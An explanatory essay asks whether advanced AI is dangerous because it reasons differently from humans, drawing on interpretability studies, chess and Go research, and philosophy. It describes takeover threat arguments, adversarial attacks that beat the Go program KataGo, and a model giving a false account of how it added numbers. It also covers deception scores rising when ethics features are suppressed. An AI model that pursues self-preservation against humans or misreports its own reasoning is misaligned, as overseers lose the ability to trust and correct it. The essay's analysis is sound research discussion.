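# Is advanced AI dangerous because it reasons differently from humans?

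## The claim and the terms it uses

Some prominent warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe it as an alien mind that is dangerous because it does not reason the way people do. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a version of this idea in an essay by its chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that because machine intelligence arises from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, "we cannot assume it adheres to human ...", or that it will extend those principles to new cases as a person would.

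The process he means is training. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times on an enormous amount of hardware, producing a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. He compares studying these systems to neuroscience, where researchers can work out small mechanisms without understanding the whole.

This claim is more careful than the slogan. "We cannot assume" means only that there is no guarantee, which is a reason to investigate but not in itself a reason for drastic action. Pachocki also thinks that training can improve matters. He reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though the same alien sort of process produced both. Retellings can easily lose this care. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune report *OpenAI details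 how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes Pachocki's sentence correctly but introduces it as the view that AI is best understood as "something akin to an alien lifeform".

### How common the argument is

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) investigates what divides people who disagree about AI risk. The first version, from December 2025, uses 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model compared the two breakdowns and settled on one. A September 2026 revision sorts the arguments about human extinction into recurring patterns and counts how many speakers used each.

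One pattern carries the label "Alien AI minds evade human understanding". It has four steps:

1. A superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) need not be conscious, have a body or resemble a human mind.
2. Its thinking, its goals or its methods may therefore lie outside anything that humans can imagine.
3. Humans then fail to recognise such a mind, predict it or communicate with it.
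4. Their blindness lets it dominate or harm them.

Truong and colleagues found this argument five times, from four speakers, so it recurs among people who talk about AI in public but is not really common. The most frequent pessimistic argument in the catalogue, which appears 14 times from 12 speakers, is that very capable systems pursue goals that have no place for humans, and seek self-preservation and resources along the way. Seven speakers worried about a few powerful humans using AI to control everyone else.

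These counts are rough. Podcast guests are not a sample of expert opinion, language models did the sorting, and a couple of borderline decisions would change the rank of a pattern with only four speakers. I would put more weight on the fact that people in the catalogue also argue that AI is safe because it differs from humans.

Five speakers started from the same premise, that AI is unlike us, but concluded that it has no motive to threaten anyone. They argued that humans seek dominance because natural selection gave them that drive, whereas engineers design AI, so it has no inherent urge to dominate or even to preserve itself.

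### The second species argument

Talk of alien minds often comes with a separate argument that is easy to confuse with it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls this the "second species" argument. In the opening essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he offers it as the most succinct case for worry. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less all the intellectual work humans do. The argument is that building AGI would put a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than ours, and that this is a frightening prospect.

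Carlsmith says his argument is very far from airtight, and that the comparison with arriving aliens is loose because we get to build the AIs. The argument is about power, and style of reasoning plays no part in it. His shorthand is that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, who ended up running the planet. The AI researcher Connor Leahy gave much the same account on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying that humans, unlike chimps, go to the moon, and that humans control the planet because intelligence lets them achieve whatever they want.

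Carlsmith's essay also describes an encounter with a creature that is strange but not powerful. He retells a documentary in which a filmmaker, Craig Foster, befriends an octopus in a kelp forest off South Africa. Carlsmith treats octopuses as the paradigm of an animal both intelligent and deeply unlike us, but he notes that Foster had relatively little to fear because Foster was still the more powerful party. By contrast, the second species argument applies in full to newcomers who think exactly as we do but have vastly better technology.

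### Goals and means

In this report, *reasoning* means moving from beliefs and aims to new beliefs or decisions by any mechanism, so a person who talks a problem through and a machine that does arithmetic on large tables of numbers can both count as reasoners. The definition deliberately leaves open how similar two reasoners are.

People often start with a goal and work out how to achieve it. A woman who wants to be at her sister's birthday dinner in another city, for example, might look up the trains, book one that arrives by six and set an alarm. Being with her sister is a *final goal*, something she pursues for its own sake. Catching the train is an *instrumental goal*, which she pursues because it helps her get to the dinner. She would drop it if the dinner moved to her own street. *Instrumental rationality* is choosing the means that best serve one's goals, whatever those goals are.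 A burglar who learns when a family will be away and picks the window with the weakest lock is just as instrumentally rational as she is.

A system is *goal-directed* when it pursues a goal across changing circumstances and that goal explains and predicts its behaviour well. For example, a woman trying to reach another city will take a coach if the railway cancels her train. A wind-up toy may also cross a room and reach the door, but if a chair is in the way, it will push against the leg until its spring runs down.

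Two theses about goals come up often in writing on AI risk. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, the traveller and the burglar could both use money. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system could pursue something pointless or cruel. In the standard argument for AI risk, which relies on both theses, the danger comes from ordinary means-end reasoning in pursuit of the wrong goal.

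*Alignment* is getting an AI system to try to do what people want, or what is right by human standards. These aims can differ, and Pachocki has a name for each. A system has goal alignment if it tries to accomplish the goal people give it. It has value alignment if it holds to high-level principles and acts reasonably even when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar. When he talks about the long-term importance of alignment research, he generally means value alignment.

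### How developers build a language model

The systems at issue today are mostly large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Developers build one in two broad stages.

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. It receives the beginning of a passage and guesses the next word or fragment of a word. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely, and repeats this many times. To predict what people write, the model has to learn a good deal about how people talk, argue and behave, which lets it imitate many different sorts of writer. A *persona* is a character, with beliefs and traits, that a language model has learned to simulate. One example is the polite assistant who answers users' questions.

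The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a piece of code, and a checker scores the attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers teach conduct in the same way. According to Pachocki, the grader in this case is usually another AI, which compares the model's actions with a written "spec" or "constitution" and rewards the model based on how well they match.

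Training of this kind also led to reasoning models, which generate text called a *chain of thought* before they answer or act. This text may contain a plan, a calculation or a review of an earlier mistake. It is one of the few places where an outsider can read something that resembles the model's reasoning, though it may not faithfully reflect what the model is doing.

No training can cover every situation a model will encounter. *Generalisation* is how a model's training affects its behaviour in situations the training did not cover. For example, a model that has learned to be honest with customers may or may not be honest when it negotiates with another AI.

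"Alien" is therefore a slightly awkward word for a language model. Its training is nothing like a childhood, but the training data is mostly human writing. Pachocki's premise is about the training process, and it doesn't establish how human the resulting reasoning will be.

### The bare argument and its missing premises

Without its qualifications, the alien-mind warning comes down to this:

- Advanced AI will reason unlike humans.
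- So advanced AI is dangerous.

The inference from unfamiliar reasoning to danger fails as it stands. A conventional chess program reasons quite unlike us, searching through far more positions than a human player could consider, and it is harmless. Familiar reasoning doesn't guarantee safety either. A human tyrant wants things, worries about rivals and rewards his friends, and he is dangerous even though most people could easily follow his thinking.

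A defender might exclude the chess program because the argument is about *advanced* AI, but then the argument relies on the AI's power rather than on how it reasons. A defender might also say only that unfamiliar reasoning makes danger more likely. That may be true, but the argument alone gives no reason to reject the view of the speakers who argued that AI is safe because it lacks evolved drives. They think at least one difference from humans makes danger less likely.

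Leaving premises out is normal. Truong and colleagues found, in the first version of their study, that about 96% of the arguments they extracted had at least one unstated premise. The language models had to infer what was missing, assuming the speaker was coherent. Carlsmith supplies some of the missing material for his own two-sentence argument in a footnote, where he says that, if there is time, he adds that people could not stop a superintelligent AI whose goals turned out to conflict with theirs.

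Four premises could fill the gap in the bare argument:

1. The system is powerful.
2. It is goal-directed.
3. Its goals conflict with ours.
4. We cannot foresee or correct what it does.

The tyrant fits this list fairly well from his subjects' point of view. He has an army, he pursues his aims persistently and at their expense, and they cannot remove him even if they can foresee what he will do. The chess program fits only partly. It pursues checkmate relentlessly, and strong players often fail to foresee its moves. But it cannot act beyond the board, its wins deprive nobody of anything they need, and anyone can switch it off.

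Given these four premises, it is less clear what the original one about unlike reasoning adds. A powerful system that pursued goals opposed to ours, and that nobody could correct, would be dangerous however it reasoned. If alien reasoning matters, it presumably does so by making one of the four premises more likely to be true. In the argument from the podcast, it mainly supports the claim that humans won't be able to predict what AI does. But that argument also mentions unfamiliar *goals* alongside unfamiliar thinking and methods, and unfamiliar goals bear more directly on whether the system's aims conflict with ours. A mind could pursue familiar goals in baffling ways, or pursue something no human would want through reasoning any human could follow, so unfamiliar goals and unfamiliar reasoning need separate evidence.

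## The ways in which AI reasoning differs from human reasoning

"Reasoning unlike ours" can mean at least five things, and a system may be strange in one respect and ordinary in the others. Suppose that a human engineer and an AI system each have to decide whether a heavy lorry may cross an old bridge. They could differ in:

- *Mechanism*, the internal steps that take each of them from the question to an answer. The engineer might do long division on paper while the AI combines several rough estimates.
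- *Concepts*, the ideas that each uses to sort the world. The AI might group bridges by a pattern of vibration for which engineers have no name.
- *Inference and effort*, meaning which kinds of argument come easily to each, and which problems take them longest.
- *Errors*, the situations in which each goes wrong. A tired engineer might misread a digit, whereas the AI might misjudge any bridge with striped railings.
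- *Weighing*, or how much each consideration counts in the decision. The engineer might close the bridge over a slight risk to the driver, and the AI might give more weight to the delivery.

Researchers have looked for differences of all five kinds, mostly in separate studies of quite different systems.

### Mechanism: adding 36 and 59

A language model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and people can't tell how the model reached an answer just by reading them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, out of 30 million *features*. These are components that often respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. For a given question, the researchers traced which features activated which others and drew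 the result as a diagram. They then suppressed or replaced some of the features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as they had predicted from the diagram.

One of their questions was 36 + 59. Schools teach children to add the ones, carry and then add the tens. The model follows two routes at the same time:

1. On the rough route, features for the approximate sizes of the numbers ("something near 36", "something near 60") activate a feature for sums near 92.
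2. On the exact route, features for the last digits activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their trace of that conversation showed the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain sums and to do them in separate ways. It learns to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to do them through many small adjustments during training, without anyone writing down the method.

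The model's method may partly resemble human mental arithmetic. Many people also memorise the table of one-digit sums, and a shopper who adds 36 and 59 in her head may well think "a bit under a hundred" before she works out the last digit. People are also unaware of much of their own mental processing. Nobody can report how their visual system puts a face together, for example. The model's false explanation of how it adds seems more troubling than the arithmetic itself, because it is exactly what a schoolchild would say and would lead a listener to conclude that the model adds the way we do.

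The model also uses its addition circuitry where a person might not notice any adding. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active just before the model produced the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

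Other traces look much more like textbook reasoning. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represents Texas, then uses that to reach Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California makes it answer Sacramento. When it writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates candidate rhymes before starting the second line, then writes the line to end on one of them. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in her upper right side, it represents pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that nobody has mentioned. It then suggests asking about her vision, which pre-eclampsia can disturb. Suppressing the pre-eclampsia features makes it suggest asking about her appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

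These cases show what can happen inside a model, but they are weak evidence of what is typical. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Even in these examples, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The examples probably also overrepresent reasoning that resembles our own. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that methods that start from human labels are especially good at finding what a model shares with humans. Anything else is harder to recognise and so less likely to end up in a diagram.

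### Mechanism: something like a workspace

Later Claude models show a larger-scale similarity to human thought, involving the difference between what people can report and the much larger amount of processing they don't notice. Global workspace theory, an influential neuroscientific account of this difference, holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these processors can read.

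Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether anything in a language model plays this role. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later. They estimated these patterns by averaging the effects of small internal changes over a thousand varied passages. The averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words rather than what it is about to output. They call the part of the model's activity made up of these patterns the J-space.

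In one of several tests like the Dallas one, the model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answers 8, and the word "spider" appears in its J-space even though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 such two-step questions with a randomly chosen replacement, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement 70% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 54% of the time.

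The J-space holds a small share of the model's activity but seems to have a disproportionate influence on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split each of the model's internal representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. When they replaced it with the inside part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the outside part.

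Routine work appears to bypass this workspace. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model was still using information about the original language, but from outside the J-space, which it relies on for reporting and flexible inference. The pattern was much the same across eight passages.

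The researchers also suppressed the ten most active J-space patterns throughout a band of the model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. The model could still classify sentiment, judge grammar and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when they applied the suppression most broadly. Its performance on maths problems suffered less if it could write out its working, much as people find long calculations easier on paper. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept show up in the J-space more than not mentioning it did, similar to the difficulty people have when told not to think about a white bear.

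Gurnee and colleagues list several important differences from the brain:

- Human workspaces rely on loops of activity that can sustain a thought for as long as it is useful. A language model does a fixed number of processing steps for each word fragment and has no loops within them, so it can only think for longer by writing something down and reading it back.
- The model can retrieve earlier internal states from anywhere in the text before it, whereas human working memory fades within seconds.
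- The J-space is also made of words, so far as anyone can tell. People can hold an image or an intended movement in mind without putting it into words.

The model's unspoken reasoning may appear to consist of words partly because the tool can only find concepts named by a single token, which is a word or word fragment that the model handles as a unit. The researchers also could not make sense of some readouts. The study looked for properties listed by a theory of the human brain, so it was better suited to finding similarities to humans than to finding something with no human counterpart. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), addresses the separate question of whether such a structure has anything to do with consciousness. For the question of danger, the useful finding is that people can read and alter some of a model's unspoken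 reasoning.

### Concepts: what AlphaZero taught grandmasters

AI reasoning can also differ from human reasoning in the concepts it uses. An AI might use concepts that humans haven't thought of but can learn, or concepts that humans could never form, a possibility that Pierucci and colleagues want to investigate. The best evidence for the learnable kind comes from chess.

AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It combines a neural network, which assesses positions, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered accurately from the trained network, even though it never studied human games and was not rewarded for resembling human players. Certain ideas seem to be useful because of the nature of chess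 itself, so both humans and AlphaZero found them.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people had missed. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rated as worse. They then searched for a direction in the network's internal activity, *v*, that tended to be more present along the preferred line. If *z*⁺ is the activity at some point on the preferred line and *z*⁻ is the activity at the same point on a worse one, the basic condition is that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every point. The method favours a *v* that draws on as little of the network's activity as possible, so that it captures one idea.

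Most such directions would be useless or already known, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, a concept had to be teachable, meaning that seeing examples of it helped another AI agent play similar positions. Second, it had to be new. To test this, they used 17,184 positions to compare the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on grandmasters' games, and kept concepts that carried information particular to AlphaZero's games.

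In one chess example, White has its queen and rooks lined up near a weakened black king. Most strong players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero, playing White, instead moves its queen back to its first row to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to respond, but according to the study, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

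In the final test, four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried positions that called for the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in other examples, and then tried again. The results suggest that they got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, and their comments showed that they understood and appreciated its plans. A test with four players can only show that such teaching is possible, but it is still quite strong evidence against the idea that humans can't understand a concept if a machine found it first.

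Teaching the players took a lot of work, though. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which had introduced the project two years earlier, warned that this kind of knowledge is often hard to extract and may be hard to understand or learn from. Chess is also an easier case than most fields, because the players and the machine already shared a board, a set of rules and a clear measure of success, and the players could pick up an idea from examples without anyone putting it into words. The researchers found the concepts difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

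Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero differ less in their basic ideas than in when they apply them. Human players learn early on which considerations belong to which kinds of position, and these habits steer them away from some good moves. AlphaZero formed its own associations. If they're right, much of the chess that looks alien combines fairly familiar ideas in new ways.

### Patterns of inference and effort

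In a valid argument, the conclusion follows from the premises whatever the argument is about. People are bad at ignoring the subject matter. Many accept the argument "All roses need water; all flowers need water; so all roses are flowers" because they know that roses are flowers. But it is invalid, since replacing "roses" with "dogs" makes the conclusion false while the premises stay true. Psychologists call this influence of prior beliefs a content effect.

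*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks (2022)* compared language models with people on three kinds of logic problem. The first was to judge whether one statement follows from another, and the second was to judge whether short arguments like the one about roses are valid. The third was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. In a standard version, four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, but most people choose differently. They do much better when the rule is about something like drinking age, because it is obvious that they should check the person with the beer and the person who is too young.

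The models showed many of the same patterns as people, including answering more accurately when the content supported the correct inference. This matters for the alien-mind argument because these systems had picked up one of the best-known human departures from the cold formal logic that people often associate with machines. The models are now several generations old and came before reasoning models, so the result is mostly of historical interest as a measure of ability. The models may mix belief with logic for the same reasons people do, or they may have learned the pattern from text written by people who mix the two.

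In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the time people took on problems with the length of models' chains of thought on the same problems, a rough measure of the models' effort. The models produced longer chains of thought on problems that took people longer, and also on the types of problem that were slower for people overall. Nobody had trained the models to match human response times, so simple imitation is a less obvious explanation for the similarity.

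Humans and AI models can find the same problem hard but approach it differently. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Priyanka Kargupta et al., 2025) compares chains of thought from many models with transcripts of people thinking aloud. The comparison covers elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science, such as setting subgoals, checking one's progress and changing how one represents a problem. People more often organised a problem into nested parts and monitored their own reasoning, whereas models tended to go straight from one step to the next. The models were especially rigid on open-ended problems, where a wider range of strategies would have helped. Their performance often improved when they were given guidance on how to structure their reasoning, so they evidently had some abilities that they did not use unprompted.

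These two results are broadly compatible. De Varda and colleagues measured how much text a model produced, while Kargupta and colleagues studied how the reasoning was organised. Both use written reasoning as a stand-in for the model's internal reasoning, and the example of the carried 1 shows why that is risky. People thinking aloud also leave out a great deal.

### Errors: altered images and rings of stones

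An AI system's errors can reveal differences from human reasoning that aren't visible when it answers correctly. The classic example is the adversarial image. An attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly, say of a panda, and changes many of its pixels by a tiny amount. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now labels it as something else, often with high confidence. The changes look like faint noise, but the attacker has calculated which way to adjust each pixel to push the classifier towards the wrong answer.

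A person and a classifier can therefore agree on thousands of ordinary photographs while relying on different features. But Carlsmith, in an essay about whether AIs with alien motivations could be safe, notes that image models classify in somewhat non-human ways but can still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. Both points seem right. How much the hidden difference matters depends on how often the system receives inputs that expose it, and on whether someone is trying to construct such inputs.

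Go programs are a more striking example because they failed at a task they perform much better than humans. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won almost every game, even against KataGo at superhuman settings, but amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

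The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones with a closed loop of its own stones, then surrounds that loop from outside. A competent human player would see the danger in time, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it is too late to save the loop. The attack was simple enough for Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, to learn and use to beat top programs without a computer's help.

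Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then tested three ways to repair the flaw: training on positions that people had constructed to show the problem, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained to beat the defended program. Many of the new attacks were variations on the earlier ones with ringed stones, so the defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular traps but not the general idea behind them.

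The attacks on KataGo show that its superhuman skill in ordinary games came with a blind spot in positions that those games rarely reach. It would be unfair to conclude that KataGo doesn't understand Go, since it beats everyone who plays normally. Humans also have blind spots, which stage magicians exploit, but we know about most of ours and share them with other people, so we have built rules and habits around them. A machine's blind spots may be in places that nobody has thought to check.

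### What a decision weighs

Two people may agree on the facts, reason equally well and still decide differently, because one gives more weight to saving lives and the other to national prestige. An AI could differ from people in the same way.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with language models of the time in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams and chose how to respond as the crisis developed. The models received the same scenario and either chose directly for a team or first simulated a discussion among its members. At a high level, the models and the experts agreed considerably, but they differed in particular actions and strategic tendencies. The direction of these differences depended on the model and on how the researchers had set up the simulation.

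The simulated discussions had little of the disagreement one would expect from a real team. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices, though one might expect those traits to matter most. These results are a reason not to use such models as stand-ins for human players, but they don't reveal a stable set of machine values, since the choices varied with the model and the set-up. Newer models may well behave differently.

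The workspace experiments offer another way to study how a model weighs considerations, by looking at which ones are active when it decides. In a small example, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a record of its past choices between A and B, told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in its J-space before it answered. Swapping these words between the two cases reversed the choice in both directions.

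The researchers then tried to change what the model takes into account. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, without training it on the task itself. Its conduct improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" became active in the J-space while it worked. On a test of deception, suppressing a set of ethics-related words raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, which undid part of the improvement. At least some of what a model takes into account can therefore be seen and trained, though the partial reversal suggests that influences other than the suppressed words also contributed.

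### Speed, copying and memory

Some of the most obvious differences between AI and people are in capacity. A model can produce text faster than anyone can read it. Its developers can run many copies at once, all with the same skills, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and train. A model can also consult everything in a long document, while information fades from a person's working memory.

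None of this requires unfamiliar reasoning. A firm that employed, say, a thousand copies of one ordinary accountant, each working around the clock at a hundred times the normal speed, would have an enormous advantage over its rivals, even though every step would look like an accountant's work. Schut and colleagues draw a related distinction between raw computing power and new knowledge or ways of reasoning as possible sources of superhuman skill.

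A large enough difference in memory can change how a system reasons as well as what it produces. For example, a model can look up its earlier internal states, so its workspace doesn't need to carry them from moment to moment. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the workspace's contents may therefore change more abruptly than human thoughts do. Still, capacity mainly affects how much a system can do, so it belongs with the premise that the system is powerful.

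### Likeness depends on the level of description

How human an AI model's arithmetic looks depends on how closely one examines it. When adding 36 and 59, the model and a schoolchild get the same answer, and both rely on a memorised table of one-digit sums, but they handle the tens differently. At the physical level, the comparison becomes almost meaningless, because the child's brain is made of neurons and the model runs on computer chips.

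In his essay on alien motivations, Carlsmith argues that the relevant level for comparing AIs with humans is the overall pattern of behaviour. For safety, he thinks the question is whether an AI's behaviour diverges from a human-like pattern in practice and in catastrophic ways. He argues that pointing to the tangle of circuits and rules of thumb behind an AI's behaviour isn't enough to show this, because human behaviour has similar origins, and neither is showing that the AI's circuits work differently. He still gets a creepy sense of an alien mind from the odd wording of some current models' chains of thought.

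His warning is a good response to arguments that infer danger directly from strange circuits. But behavioural evidence covers only the situations somebody has observed, which limits what we can conclude from it. A model that answers 95 may have carried the 1, used two parallel routes or memorised that particular sum. We could tell which only by testing it on harder cases or intervening inside it. Similarly, KataGo looked like an excellent human player until it faced opponents who did not play like excellent humans.

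Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared process than shared successes, because there is usually one right answer and many ways to be wrong. A match in the pattern of difficulty, as in the comparison of response times with chains of thought, is also unlikely to occur by accident. But language models, unlike chess programs, learn from human text. A model could therefore reproduce a human mistake by imitating the people who made it, using a process that no human used.

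Experiments that change a model's internal representations avoid some of these problems. When replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changes its answer from 8 to 6, it is hard to argue that the model had only memorised the sentence. But a finding about one kind of question in one model doesn't automatically apply to everything else that model does. For someone who only wants to know whether a system will do its usual job tomorrow, a long record of good behaviour may be more useful than a diagram of its circuits, though the diagram becomes valuable when the job changes.

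### Which differences could bear on danger

The way a system weighs things is the difference most directly connected to danger, because it bears on whether the system's goals conflict with ours. But current measurements don't establish that models weigh things in a consistent, inhuman way.

Differences in mechanism and concepts matter mostly because they could stop people from foreseeing or correcting what a system does. If a model can give a fluent but false account of how it added two numbers, people also have reason to check its account of why it moved money or deleted a file. A plan based on an unfamiliar concept may look like a mistake until it succeeds, as AlphaZero's queen move might to a spectator. The chess study and the J-space experiments show that researchers can sometimes understand these differences, but they relied on access to the system's internals and a good deal of time,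 which someone supervising a fast system may not have.

The findings on inference and effort give little support to the argument that AI is dangerous because it reasons differently from humans. Models that accept plausible conclusions too readily, or that struggle with problems people also find hard, may cause trouble, but human institutions already deal with that kind of trouble. Rigid reasoning on open-ended problems could lead to bad decisions, though it seems as likely to make a system less capable as more dangerous.

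Unfamiliar errors are a more serious worry, because they can do damage without any hostile goal. A system may pass every test its developers think of and then fail on an input that none of them would have found difficult. Attackers can also search for such inputs. These flaws also weaken the case that advanced AI would outwit everyone, since a blind spot in the Go program KataGo let an amateur beat it. How much harm an error does depends on what the system controls. A Go program that overlooks a ring of stones only loses a game, but a similar blind spot in a program that runs a power grid could leave a city without electricity.

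## Whether a mind could reason in a wholly non-human way

The differences described so far are partial. The Go program KataGo has a strange blind spot but otherwise plays superbly, and a language model adds 36 and 59 in an odd way but still gets 95. A more extreme claim is that an AI could reason in a way that has nothing in common with ours, with its own logic, concepts and idea of what counts as a reason. Philosophers were arguing about whether the idea of such a mind makes sense long before AI systems existed.

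### Frege's logical aliens

In the preface to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege attacked psychologism, the view that the laws of logic only describe how people happen to think. He imagined meeting beings whose laws of thought contradict ours, so that they often reach opposite conclusions. A believer in psychologism could only say that each group's laws hold for that group. Frege called the beings' way of thinking a "hitherto unknown kind of madness".

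Under the law of non-contradiction, a statement and its negation can't both be true. A traveller who rejected this law could believe both that the ice on a river will hold her weight and that it won't, and see no conflict to resolve. She would have reason both to cross and to stay on the bank, so her beliefs wouldn't help her decide.

Philosophers now call Frege's beings *logical aliens*, a term that Maksudova-Eliseeva (2020), in *Logical aliens and where to find them*, credits to James Conant. Maksudova-Eliseeva takes Frege to hold that nobody could reason successfully by these beings' laws. *Logical Aliens?* (2022) defends a similar view, that the basic laws of logic hold independently of us, so beings whose thinking violated them would be in error. Some other readers take Frege to mean that the beings wouldn't be thinking at all. This disagreement makes little difference to whether advanced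 AI is dangerous, because a being that was systematically wrong about what follows from what would not be able to outmanoeuvre anyone.

Someone who makes an ordinary mistake in logic, such as accepting the bad argument about roses, will usually see the problem when a friend makes the same argument about dogs, whereas a logical alien would see the counterexample and still accept the argument. A few logicians, including Graham Priest, hold that some contradictions are true. But they use a logic designed to stop those contradictions from implying every other claim, and their colleagues can follow their arguments.

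### Davidson's argument from interpretation

Frege assumed that we could find out what his beings thought. The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked what finding out would involve. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the idea that two groups could have systems of concepts so different that neither could translate the other's language. His argument goes roughly like this:

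1. Having a system of concepts goes with having a language. A wholly alien system of concepts would therefore belong to a language that we could not translate at all.
2. We can't work out what a speaker's words mean without knowing a good deal about what she believes, and we can't work out her beliefs in any detail without understanding her words.
3. At the start, the most we can observe is which sentences she accepts as true, and when. Her acceptance depends on both what she means and what she believes, so it doesn't tell us either one by itself.
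4. The only way in is to assume that she is right about most things, by our lights. We match each of her sentences with circumstances that, as far as we can tell, obtain when she accepts it.
5. If this works, we have found someone who agrees with us about most things. If it fails completely, we have no grounds for thinking that her noises are speech or that she has beliefs.

He concludes that we could never have good grounds for thinking that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike ours.

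The assumption in step 4 is known as the principle of charity. Davidson illustrates it with a friend who watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently than we do and hasn't misjudged the mast. We can only reach that conclusion by assuming he sees the boat, the masts and the water much as we do. In *Radical Interpretation*, another paper from this period, Davidson adds that we must find the speaker's beliefs largely consistent.

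Davidson doubts that a chain of translators could show us that a mind was wholly alien. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If a Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. The same doubt would arise if a language model produced a statement that it was translating a second AI's messages, which no human could read.

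The argument's weak point is its move from what we could recognise to what could exist, since a creature might be thinking even if we could never have evidence of it. Davidson tries to close this gap by arguing that an alien system of concepts would have to be "largely true but not translatable", and that we don't understand what truth is for a language apart from translating it. Many philosophers accept the point about charity but not this further step. The gap matters to the question of danger because a system could do damage before anybody had settled whether it had beliefs.

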